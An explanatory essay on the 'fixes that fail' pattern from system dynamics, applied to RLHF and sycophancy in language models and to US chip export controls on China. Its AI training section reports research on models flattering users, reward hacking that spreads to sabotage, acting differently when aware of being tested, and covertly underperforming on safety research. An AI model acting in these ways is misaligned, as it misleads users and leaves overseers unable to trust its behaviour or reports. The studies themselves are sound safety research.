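# Fixes that fail: unintended consequences of AI safety and policy interventions

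## What "fixes that fail" means and how to test for it

"Fixes that fail" is a pattern in which a remedy reduces a problem at first but causes a delayed side effect that restores or worsens the same problem. The idea comes from system dynamics, a method of modelling how problems change over time, which Jay Forrester and others developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from the 1950s. People in that field call it a system archetype, a small set of feedback loops that recurs in many settings and tends to produce a recognisable course of events. Some writers call it "fixes that backfire".

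Critics have made claims of this kind about training AI models to behave well, restricting chip exports to China, and founding AI companies to promote safety. Such claims are easy to make and hard to check, so the definition has to be strict enough that a case can fail to meet it.

Peter Senge brought the archetypes to a wide audience in his management book *The Fifth Discipline* (1990). According to Saybrook University's *Systems archetypes*, he and his colleagues built on notes by John Sterman, a pioneer of system dynamics. Senge described nine archetypes, Wolstenholme and Corben proposed reducing them to four in 1993, and Braun's *The System Archetypes* (2002) listed ten, so the list is partly a matter of taste. The core of "fixes that fail" has stayed stable. In Senge's account, as Dowling, MacDonald and Richardson summarise it in *Simulation of Systems Archetypes* (1995), a solution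 works in the short term but has unforeseen long-term consequences, and people usually respond to these by applying the same solution again, more forcefully.

*Fixes That Fail* (Kim, 1999) uses credit-card debt as an everyday example. A household runs short of cash and covers the gap with a card. This closes the gap at once, but the next month's card payment is larger, so the household runs short by a larger amount and borrows more.

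Borrowing creates two loops. The first is a balancing loop, a chain of causes that pushes a quantity back towards a target. A bigger shortfall leads to more borrowing, which shrinks the shortfall. The second is a reinforcing loop, in which a change feeds back to enlarge itself. Borrowing adds to the debt, which raises the monthly payments and widens the shortfall. The borrowing brings relief the same day, but the interest takes months to have a noticeable effect.

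People keep using the card because of that delay. Kim points out that the delay hides the link between cause and effect, and he describes companies that promote the manager who made a problem go away, then fire the successor when it comes back. But people usually know that a quick fix has drawbacks, according to *Fixes That Fail*, a 1990 newsletter article from The Systems Thinker. The pain of doing nothing is just more immediate. A side effect can therefore be foreseen and still fit the pattern, as long as nobody intended it.

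### A model with numbers

Dowling and colleagues turned Senge's diagram into equations that a computer could run. Their first model tracks the problem, the side effect, and a running average of recent fixes that supplies the delay. At each step:

- fix = 0.25 × problem
- new problem = problem − fix + harm from the side effect
- new side effect = side effect + 0.88 × average fix − 0.1 × side effect
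- new average fix = average fix + (fix − average fix) ÷ 1

The problem starts at 100, the average fix at 25 and the side effect at 0. The share of the fix that turns into side effect is 0.88, and the fraction of the side effect that fades each step is 0.1. The removal rate of 25 percent comes from the paper's appendix, which contains the working code, but the body text gives 10 percent. Because the last line divides by 1, the average fix equals the previous step's fix when the model runs in whole steps.

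A table converts the size of the side effect into harm, the amount added to the problem at each step. The harm is 0 for a side effect of 20 or less, 1 at 30, 12.5 at 50, 26 at 80 and 49 at 100, with linear interpolation between entries.

In the counterfactual, nobody applies the fix, so no side effect arises and the problem stays at 100 forever. The table below shows two runs with the fix, calculated in whole steps and rounded. They differ only in the share of the fix that turns into a side effect.

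| Step | Problem (share 0.88) | Side effect (share 0.88) | Problem (share 0.2) | Side effect (share 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 75 | 22 | 75 | 5 |
| 2 | 56 | 42 | 56 | 10 |
| 3 | 50 | 54 | 42 | 12 |
| 4 | 51 | 61 | 32 | 14 |
| 5 | 55 | 66 | 24 | 15 |
| 6 | 60 | 71 | 18 | 15 |
| 7 | 67 | 76 | 13 | 14 |
| 8 | 74 | 81 | 10 | 14 |
| 9 | 83 | 88 | 8 | 13 |
| 10 | 97 | 95 | 6 | 12 |
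| 11 | 116 | 104 | 4 | 11 |

The first case uses the paper's share of 0.88. In the first step, the fix removes 25 units of the problem and creates 22 units of side effect. In the second, it removes another 19, and the side effect, barely over the harmless level, adds only 0.2 back to the problem. By step 3 the problem has halved and the fix looks successful. But the side effect has reached 54, enough to add 14 to the problem per step, while the fix removes only 12.5, a quarter of the remaining 50. The problem then grows, and at step 11 it passes its starting level.

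With a share of 0.2, the side effect peaks just under 15, below the 20 at which harm begins, and the problem keeps shrinking by a quarter each step. The fix works even though every arrow in the diagram is the same as before. It stops working at a share somewhere between 0.5 and 0.6, and the only way to know which side of that threshold a real policy falls on is to measure its share.

Dowling and colleagues found that a stronger fix does not rescue the failing case, because it also produces a larger side effect. Doubling the removal rate to a half confirms this. The problem drops to 34 by step 2 but is back at 84 by step 5, compared with 55 at that step under the weaker fix. Where it ends up depends on what one assumes beyond the end of the harm table. If harm stays at its last value, the problem rises slowly back towards 98; if harm keeps rising at the same slope, the problem passes 100 at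 step 6. The paper's claim that the reinforcing loop grows until it dominates, however large the fix, is broader than its equations allow. The run with a share of 0.2 is a counterexample.

Richardson, one of the paper's three authors, had a more general objection to loop diagrams. His *Problems in Causal Loop Diagrams Revisited* uses the example of an epidemic. The usual diagram has an arrow from the infection rate to the number of people who can still catch the disease, with a label meaning that the two move in opposite directions. This implies that the number rises when infections slow down, but it keeps falling, only more slowly, because every infection removes someone from the pool. Likewise, in the model above, the fix shrinks from 25 to 14 over the opening steps while the problem falls throughout. The signs on the arrows are not enough to predict how a system behaves, which also depends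 on what accumulates, what drains it and how fast.

Schaffernicht (2007), in *Causality and diagrams for system dynamics*, would keep loop diagrams out of teaching and leave them to experienced modellers. That seems too harsh, since a diagram is a decent way to state a hypothesis, but it isn't evidence for that hypothesis. Many public claims that a policy has backfired are little more than a diagram put into words.

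### Five tests

Each part of the model corresponds to something that a critic would have to show about a real case.

1. The fix helped at first. In the model the problem halves before it returns. A remedy that never improved anything is merely ineffective. The yardstick has to stay the same throughout, because organisations often come to accept poor performance as normal, as Kim warns, and a problem can then seem solved when people have only stopped noticing it.

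2. A harmful side effect followed after a delay. An assessment at step 3 would find nothing but success. Kim suggests judging a fix over at least three or four times the length of the delay. For a recent policy this can mean that nobody is yet in a position to say.

3. The fix caused the side effect. The equations guarantee this, since nothing else feeds the side effect. In the world many things might. Nor does the shape of the curve prove the mechanism: Dowling and colleagues built a second model with a different structure, and it produced much the same dip and rise. A critic needs evidence of the link itself, such as records of why people acted as they did, or a comparison with places where nobody applied the fix.

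4. The side effect feeds the same problem. Yaqoob, Usama and colleagues (2018), in *On Analyzing Self-Driving Networks*, offer a computer-network example that shows how slippery this can be. Engineers enlarged the buffers that hold data waiting to be sent, so as to lose less of it, and got "bufferbloat", in which data sits in long queues and arrives late. Lateness is not loss. If the problem was lost data, this was a trade-off, and it becomes a fix that fails only if one redefines the problem as poor connections in general. A critic should therefore say what the problem is before looking at the results.

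5. The side effect is large enough to cancel the gain. This is the difference between 0.88 and 0.2. The comparison is with the counterfactual, which in real life seldom stays flat. A problem that doubled after the fix might have tripled without it, and in that case the fix worked.

Most loose talk of "backfiring" goes wrong on the last test, because people use the word for three different results. In the first, a side effect cancels part of the gain. With the share in the model set to 0.5, the problem stands at 19 at step 11, compared with 4 if there were no side effect and 100 if there were no fix. This fix is disappointing but well worth having. In the second, the side effect cancels the whole gain, and things end where they would have been anyway. In the third, things end worse than if nobody had done anything. Only the second and third results count as fixes that fail.

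The result also depends on when the fix is judged. In the run with a share of 0.88, the fix is a success at step 3, makes little net difference at step 10 and does net harm at step 11. Even so, the problem adds up to 885 over all twelve rows of the table, against 1,200 with no fix. A failing fix can still give people time, and Kim accepts quick fixes if people use that time to address the root cause.

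The tests leave out one part of Senge's description, the urge to apply the fix again. That urge is built into the model, where people apply the fix at every step in proportion to the problem. But a real policy can stay unchanged for years and still undo its own benefits. Reapplying the fix makes the damage worse and is a useful warning sign, but the failure does not depend on it.

### Patterns that look similar

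The pattern most similar to "fixes that fail" is "shifting the burden", in which a quick fix weakens the lasting solution. Suppose a company props up falling sales with discounts. If customers come to think less of the product and stop buying it at full price, sales fall again, which makes the discounts a fix that fails. If the company also moves money from new products to promotions, it is shifting the burden, because new products would have restored sales for good. The example comes from The Systems Thinker's *Using "Fixes That Fail" to Get Off the Problem-Solving Treadmill*, which says that one pattern usually contains the beginnings of the other.

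Dowling and colleagues also modelled this pattern. With the quick fix on, the symptom falls by about 40 percent and levels off. With it off, the symptom first gets worse and then declines almost to zero, because the real cure has been able to develop. So the quick fix does harm even though the problem never comes back. The harm is the better outcome that people gave up, which is much harder to see in the data.

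Kim's *Systems Archetypes at a Glance* describes escalation as a pattern in which one side acts to make itself safer, the other feels threatened and responds, and tension keeps rising although each wanted only safety. Escalation overlaps with "fixes that fail" when a fix sets it off. To call such a case a fix that fails, a critic has to show that the rival's response brought back the original problem and that the rival would not have made the same move anyway.

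All of these are kinds of unintended consequence. The classic treatment of the subject is the sociologist Robert Merton's 1936 paper "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action". Merton pointed out that an unforeseen result is not necessarily unwelcome. One cause he listed was the "imperious immediacy of interest", where someone wants the direct result so badly that they don't consider what comes after, much like the household reaching for its credit card. Most unintended consequences are not fixes that fail, because many are welcome and many of the harmful ones affect something other than the original problem.

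### Hirschman's warning

The economist Albert Hirschman thought that people claim this sort of failure far too often. In *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (1988), a lecture that grew into his book *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), he traced the "perverse effect", the claim that a reform will produce the exact opposite of its aim, through two centuries of arguments against reform. Edmund Burke used it against the French Revolution, Gustave Le Bon against universal suffrage, and Charles Murray against American welfare programmes. Hirschman made the account repetitive on purpose. If people make the same argument against every reform, its popularity probably has little to do with the facts of any one of them.

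Hirschman also criticized system dynamics. Forrester had written in 1971 that "at times programs cause exactly the reverse of desired results", and Hirschman called the article a good example of "intellectual terrorism", in which only the computer specialist can understand society and everyone else must take his word. He read Forrester as holding that any attempt to improve society makes matters worse. That reading is unfair, because Forrester said only that this happens "at times". But Hirschman had a point about the authority that a model lends to a claim, and the two runs above show how little we can conclude from the structure alone.

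Hirschman divided the standard objections to reform into three types, perversity, futility and jeopardy, and only perversity describes a fix that fails. *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022) defines a reform as perverse if it aggravates the problem it was meant to solve. A reform is futile if it would not reduce the problem at all, which rules out the early improvement that the pattern requires. It creates jeopardy if it endangers some other goal, so the harm is not to the problem the reform was meant to solve. The article finds that evidence sometimes supports these objections, but that they are often speculation.

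Hirschman also argued that true perversity is rare because some of the gain usually survives. Compulsory seat belts may make some drivers careless and so cause a few extra accidents, but the total number of fatal accidents is unlikely to rise. Governments also tend to notice and correct their mistakes because they make policy in small, repeated steps.

That last reason is weaker when a side effect takes longer to appear. Officials can see a side effect that shows up within a year or two and change course. If it takes a decade, those who chose the policy may have moved on, and the early improvement will have persuaded everyone else to continue. Hirschman's confidence is therefore better justified for quick side effects than for slow ones, and he did concede that perverse effects "do show up here and there".

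Hirschman's best evidence came from Colombia, where a 1936 land reform law was meant to turn tenants into owners. Most local accounts held that it had done the reverse, because landowners threw their tenants off the land and left them as landless labourers. The story fits the pattern, but Hirschman grew suspicious of how automatically people repeated it. He went through the historical record and concluded that the law had a variety of useful accomplishments. Under the tests, anyone who says that a fix has failed must likewise show the early gain, the mechanism and the size of the harm, compared with a fair estimate of what would have happened otherwise. Defenders of the policy, in turn, cannot dismiss a claim that meets all five tests by calling it reactionary.

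## Training that creates or hides failures in AI models

AI companies train language models to be helpful, truthful and safe, but critics say this training backfires in two ways. They say that training on human approval creates sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy, and that training hides failures without fixing them. If the first claim is true, measured sycophancy should rise during training on approval, and if the second is true, a model should behave better in tests than it does elsewhere.

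### How a small preference grows

A language model starts as a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Developers then usually train it to imitate example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes next and has three steps.

1. People compare answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to score any answer by how much people would probably like it.
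3. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty stops the model from drifting too far from where it began.

Some developers skip the reward model and train on the choices directly. "Preference training" covers both methods.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when these steps make a model more sycophantic. In the usual version of step 2, the difference between two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer the first to the second. Suppose a user's message contains a mistake, and 55 percent of the time raters choose an answer that agrees with it over one that corrects it. The agreeing answer then scores ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45), or about 0.2, higher.

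In step 3, ideal training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × score), where β is the strength of the optimisation, and rescales the results to add up to one. Each unit of β therefore multiplies the odds of agreement by 0.55 ÷ 0.45, or 1.22. The table applies this formula to a model that starts by agreeing with 20 percent of mistakes, assuming that all agreeing answers have the same score and so do all correcting answers.

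| Optimisation strength (β) | Agreement rate if raters choose agreement 55% of the time | Agreement rate if raters choose agreement 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 23% | 17% |
| 5 | 41% | 8% |
| 10 | 65% | 3% |
| 20 | 93% | under 1% |

Training turns a slight preference among raters, whether for or against agreeing with users' mistakes, into a strong habit in the model. Real scores also vary among both the answers that agree and those that don't, so under strong optimisation a few agreeing answers with very high scores can push the model towards agreement. If the base model almost never agrees with a particular mistake, training has little agreement to amplify.

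Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models favor answers that agree with a user's false belief. They added such a belief to factual questions and had the models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. Generating more answers and keeping the highest-scoring one made sycophancy more common on those prompts, but less common on the rest, which were the majority.

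### What raters reward

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five of the AI assistants they tested. One of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 percent of questions when a user challenged it. They also analysed 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic, and found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Truthfulness helped too, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

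The evidence on training itself was mixed. As Claude 2 went through reinforcement learning, it gave more biased feedback on users' work and repeated more of their mistakes. But using the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy measured. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began.

One weakness of this research is that it can count agreement with a user as a fault even when the user is right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore checked whether the user was right first. In three datasets of human choices between answers, people chose the more agreeable answer somewhat more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. In all three, the most common result was that both answers were equally agreeable.

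Much of that preference was harmless, because it appeared where users were right. Where users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, but minus 2.3 points in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study diverse values. So human approval depends on who gives it and what they think they are judging.

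### The GPT-4o withdrawal

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25, 2025, and began to withdraw it three days later because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that qualities such as being supportive "can have unintended side effects".

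OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no pre-release test tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update.

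OpenAI's explanation for this episode is that one reward had been restraining sycophancy until other rewards diluted it. People often cite the episode as proof that RLHF causes sycophancy, which is a broader claim. OpenAI also called its explanation an "early assessment", and it published no experiment that removed the thumbs-up reward and left the other changes in place.

### How much was there before

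Comparing models across training stages gives a better counterfactual. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on each of three small models whose developers had published a copy from every stage. Before preference training, the models already scored at least 92 percent as high on sycophancy as they did after it. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five. The average change across all nine was about 0.3 points.

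The largest late rise in that study, 11.7 points on a test of agreement with users' opinions, came from a stage that rewards answers a computer can check rather than answers people like. But much of the example text for supervised fine-tuning came from larger models that had been through preference training themselves, so human approval could have shaped the small models indirectly. Yang and colleagues could not rule this out.

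*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) explains some of the disagreement by separating two behaviours. The first is shifting towards a claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B", which base models already do. The second is dropping a correct answer because the user then objects. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answers, and every model with later training gave way more often than its base. Preference training is not always the cause, since in one family of models this second behaviour was strongest after supervised fine-tuning and preference training reduced it.

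Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that base models often gave in. The results may not conflict, because Yang and colleagues' simulated users went on to offer arguments and citations, while the users in Yao and colleagues' study only objected.

The cleanest evidence that a reward can cause sycophancy comes from Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who trained copies of one small model with an AI judge in place of human raters and changed only the judge's instructions. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness, one version of the judge rewarded the value and another its opposite. The "social harmony" judge was told to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The gap in inappropriate agreement between the two sets of models grew from 0.34 points after 10 training steps to 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000.

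The effect is causal and builds up during training, as the pattern requires, but it is small, even though the researchers picked values likely to produce it. Twenty values picked at random had effects in both directions. For comparison, in the same study, placing a short profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 points across 14 finished models, without further training.

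### When a better score hides the failure

The second claim starts from the familiar problem that a test stops being a good guide to a model's other behavior once a developer has trained the model to do well on it. Sycophancy tests show how this can happen.

Yao and colleagues measured how far a model's own answer was ahead of a wrong answer suggested by a user, and how much the suggestion reduced that lead. The model switches only if the suggestion removes the whole lead. If a suggestion reduces the lead by 2 units, a model with a lead of 1 will switch and a model with a lead of 5 will not, although the suggestion moved both equally. Later training increased the leads by a factor of about two to twenty. The models therefore changed their answers less often and looked more independent, without giving the user's suggestion any less weight.

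The apparent gain disappeared in conversation. When "I think the answer is X" came before the question, the trained models switched to the wrong answer on 12 to 52 percent of the questions they could otherwise answer. When the same sentence came as a reply to their answer, the rate was 61 to 100 percent.

The wording of a test can also hide a failure. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models about personal decisions such as what to name a cat. Compared with a neutral question, "Luna is the better choice, right?" drew 4 points more agreement from the old GPT-3.5 Turbo and 28 points less from the recent GPT-6.1 Sol. A developer who tested only that phrasing could conclude that newer models no longer favor the user's choice. But "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" raised agreement in 105 of the 106 models, by 24 points on average. Neither cat name is wrong,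 so this agreement isn't an error, and the trend across generations depends partly on how Parikh worded the neutral question. Training against the word "right?" would explain the pattern, but the study doesn't show that developers did this.

Most tests are also short, but in *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had an AI system play a mistaken user who kept arguing for up to 25 turns. They counted a collapse when the tested model asserted the user's false belief or stereotype as true.

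| Model | False belief, within 5 turns | False belief, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

GPT-5.6 Terra would have had a perfect score on stereotypes if the test had stopped after five turns. In 50 to 89 percent of the collapses that Tang and colleagues analysed in models with readable reasoning, the written reasoning still contained the correct position as the model gave in. Few real users argue this stubbornly, so the figures describe performance under stress rather than in everyday use. They also cannot show what training did, because the commercial models have no untrained versions to compare them with.

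Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) comes closer to a controlled test. Reward hacking means scoring well on the training signal without doing what the designers wanted. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating could succeed. It learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded, including attempts at sabotage. Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts restored good behaviour in chat, but the misbehaviour persisted in agent tasks, where the model uses software tools to carry out a job.

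OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained models not to take covert actions, such as withholding relevant information. They found in September 2025 that these actions became much rarer, but that the models also showed more awareness of being tested. This makes it hard to know how much of the improvement would hold outside tests. In March 2025, OpenAI had found that penalising bad intentions in a model's written reasoning can hide misbehaviour without ending it.

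The cause of the failure is harder to establish in OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026). GPT-6 Astra completed about 10 percent of the graded items when the prompt framed a coding task as safety research, and about 16 percent when it framed a matched task as research on making AI more capable. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause, and reinforcement learning combines many tasks and rewards, only some of which are safety measures. A failure that is hard to see also need not come from safety training, since Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the ability to reason without writing the reasoning down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage that produces the base model.

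### Fixes that held

Three remedies prevented the wider misbehaviour in the Anthropic study: preventing the cheating, using more varied situations in safety training, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. With the third remedy, the model still learned to cheat, but the cheating no longer led to sabotage and other misconduct. Chat-only safety training therefore failed because it covered too narrow a range of situations, which developers can correct.

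Sycophancy has also fallen in some newer models. Anthropic reported scores 70 to 85 percent lower for its Claude 4.5 models than for the earlier Opus 4.1. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, using their own test, found rates of inappropriate agreement from 0.18 percent to 47.88 percent across 14 models from several companies. The lowest rates suggest that approval training doesn't make serious sycophancy unavoidable.

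A low average failure rate can still hide much higher rates on particular topics. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude was sycophantic in 9 percent of conversations where people asked it for personal guidance, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality.

Shapira and colleagues propose a more targeted remedy, which subtracts just enough from the score of agreeing answers to stop training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. In the 55 percent example, the deduction would be 0.2, which cancels the entire unwanted advantage. They have proved that this method changes the trained model as little as possible, but have not yet trained a model with it. The method also needs a reliable detector of agreement, and a model could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

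Developers can also repair their tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed in ways the company's pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused internal access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the training and monitoring, then restored limited access. Hirschman expected governments to make this kind of correction, which depends on somebody noticing the failure.

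### Which tests the claims pass

The claim that RLHF creates sycophancy passes the first test, because people rate the trained models' answers as better. It passes the second in part, because the effect can build up during training. On the third, the evidence supports only the weaker claim that RLHF adds to sycophancy. A reward can cause sycophancy, but the open models had most of theirs before preference training began. The result of the fourth test depends on the problem RLHF was meant to fix. Sycophancy brings that problem back if the aim was truthful answers, but it is mostly a trade-off if the aim was pleasant and useful conversation. The claim fails the fifth test, because no study here shows that the added sycophancy cancels the benefits of RLHF.

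The GPT-4o update is a better example of a fix that fails than RLHF as a whole. It pleased its first users, then made the product so much worse for users in general that OpenAI withdrew it. There is no firm proof of which change was responsible.

The claim that training hides failures passes the first test where behaviour really improved, as in Anthropic's chats. It passes the second when good scores reassure people until a longer or different test exposes the problem. Experiments support it on the third test, but not for the commercial models in the sycophancy studies, because their training is secret. It easily passes the fourth, because the hidden failure is the original one. It has not been shown to pass the fifth. A failure that survives training is no worse than before, so critics would have to show that the better scores led people to trust or release models they otherwise would not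 have, and that this did more harm than the training prevented.

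## Chip export controls and China's own chip industry

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Critics say the policy will backfire by building up China's own chip industry. That effect would take years to appear. If the critics are right, China should end up with at least as much AI computing power, relative to the United States, as it would have had without the controls.

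### What the controls are for

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, announced the first rules on October 7, 2022. They restricted sales of the most powerful chips, and also of chipmaking equipment so that Chinese factories could not make substitutes. BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) gave mainly military reasons, such as weapons development and faster battlefield decisions, but also cited surveillance of Chinese citizens.

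The wider aim was to keep the United States ahead of China. Less than a month earlier, National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan had said that the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible". *The Illusion of Controls* (2023), from CNAS, a Washington think tank, calls this a major change from a policy that had focused on military uses. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from CSIS, another think tank, argues that the controls are really about AI, and that they hold down China's computing power while American industrial policy raises America's. The natural measure is therefore the compute gap, the ratio of the AI computing power available in the United States to that available to Chinese firms.

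US policy has alternated between tightening and loosening. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, which the Trump administration declined to enforce. Washington later licensed some sales to China of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip. Chinese companies could also legally rent restricted chips in data centres abroad, until a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricted much of this renting. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the precision of its arithmetic, and the threshold equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule also added licence requirements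 for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk that chips sent there would end up in China.

Some people support the controls for safety reasons. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the newsletter ChinaTalk that if the United States were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months of that lead making its own models safe. If the two countries were level, it would have to worry about both unsafe Chinese models and Chinese domination. He admitted that the plan "may be futile". When he called on AI companies to slow down in September 2026, he also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

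### The backfire argument

Critics argued against the first restrictions as soon as they became public. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* sets out their premises, which lead to the conclusion in step 4.

1. Chinese chip designers could not win customers at home, because Nvidia and AMD, the leading American designers, had better chips.
2. They could not catch up, because they had too few customers. Chip design has high fixed costs, and a chip becomes more useful as more people write software for it.
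3. The controls send Chinese designers the money that used to go to American ones.
4. With that money the Chinese designers reach the scale they need to compete, and the controls lose their effect.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia argues that tighter controls would speed up China's self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American computing power, according to *Recursive Self-Denial*, a Rhodium Group research note of December 2, 2026. Huang has also said that China is "right behind us", according to the research group Epoch AI. Neither Nvidia nor Anthropic is neutral, since Nvidia would gain from selling to China and Anthropic would gain from weaker Chinese competitors.

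Step 4 is the weakest because customers' money does not produce chips if factories cannot buy the machines to make them. That is why the 2022 rules also covered equipment. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) finds that these rules have kept SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's chips, at an older generation of production technology. CFR assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, and four million in 2027. Even with this fivefold increase, Huawei's output would fall from about 5 percent of Nvidia's total computing power to 2 percent, because Nvidia's would grow faster.

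SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks the chip supply chain, is more optimistic about Chinese capacity. It forecast that SMIC's advanced production would reach 45,000 silicon wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 80,000 in 2027, enough for tens of millions of Huawei's AI processors a year if SMIC made nothing else. The two forecasts measure different things, since a count of processors doesn't reflect how powerful each one is. The processors also need high-speed memory, which the controls cover too. Epoch AI found that Chinese hardware was catching up on several measures, but that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still relied mainly on Nvidia.

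Smuggling complicates step 3. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) of SemiAnalysis estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China. Part of their evidence is that China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending there. Some of this gap is legitimate, because China records where goods were made while Taiwan records where they were first shipped, and the category includes ordinary servers. But the machines arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which suggests they are AI servers. Smuggling on this scale weakens the controls, but it also weakens the argument that they backfire, because Chinese chip designers did not gain all the customers that the controls were expected to send them.

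### What earlier restrictions did to Chinese firms

Economists have studied how American restrictions affected Chinese companies, with results that seem to conflict.

The best evidence for the critics comes from a 2007 US rule on goods with both civilian and military uses. The draft rule listed 77 product categories, and officials dropped 18 of them after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese firms that had imported goods in the 59 restricted categories with firms that had imported only goods in the dropped ones. If the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, the rule caused any difference that emerged between them after 2007.

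The restricted firms' imports of the controlled goods from all countries fell by 55.4 percent, so other foreign suppliers did not make up for the loss of American ones. The restricted firms' research spending and patenting rose sharply, including in fields unrelated to the restricted goods. The largest percentage increase was among Chinese suppliers of those goods, whose patent applications in related technologies more than quadrupled.

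The comparison is good but not perfect, because officials decided which goods to drop partly based on their military importance and whether China could buy them elsewhere. The restricted goods may therefore have been ones that Beijing already wanted to make at home. Liu and colleagues accounted for each firm's earlier growth and research, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Two other studies looked at the Entity List, a US blacklist of foreign organisations that sellers need a licence to supply. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), a World Bank study, matched 182 blacklisted firms with similar unlisted firms. Patenting fell after a listing, and the whole decline came from firms that had worked with American inventors. This suggests that patenting fell because firms lost collaborators rather than goods. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese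 Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) used company accounts from 2012 to 2024 and found that blacklisted firms shrank but did not become significantly less solvent. The study could not track whether firms had moved business to new affiliates, so some of the lost revenue may have reappeared there.

| Study | Affected firms | Comparison firms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Importers of goods restricted in 2007 | Importers of goods dropped from the draft | Research spending up 49.1%, patenting up 41.3% |
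| Liu and colleagues | Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods | Chinese suppliers of the dropped goods | Related patents up 361% |
| Cao and colleagues | Blacklisted firms | Similar firms not on the blacklist | Fewer patents, of lower quality |
| Albertson and colleagues | Blacklisted firms | Firms not on the blacklist | Revenue down 58%, employment down 33% |

These results can all be true. A rule on goods leaves a company free to buy everything else and gives it a reason to replace what it has lost, but a blacklisting cuts one company off from most American technology and can drive away its research partners. The companies that gain from a restriction may also differ from those it hurts. Cao and colleagues found a modest rise in patenting in the fields that supply technology to blacklisted ones, which fits the surge among suppliers after 2007. And a single company can shrink while it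 innovates. After its blacklisting in 2019, Huawei lost Google's services and access to the newest chips, and developed its own operating system.

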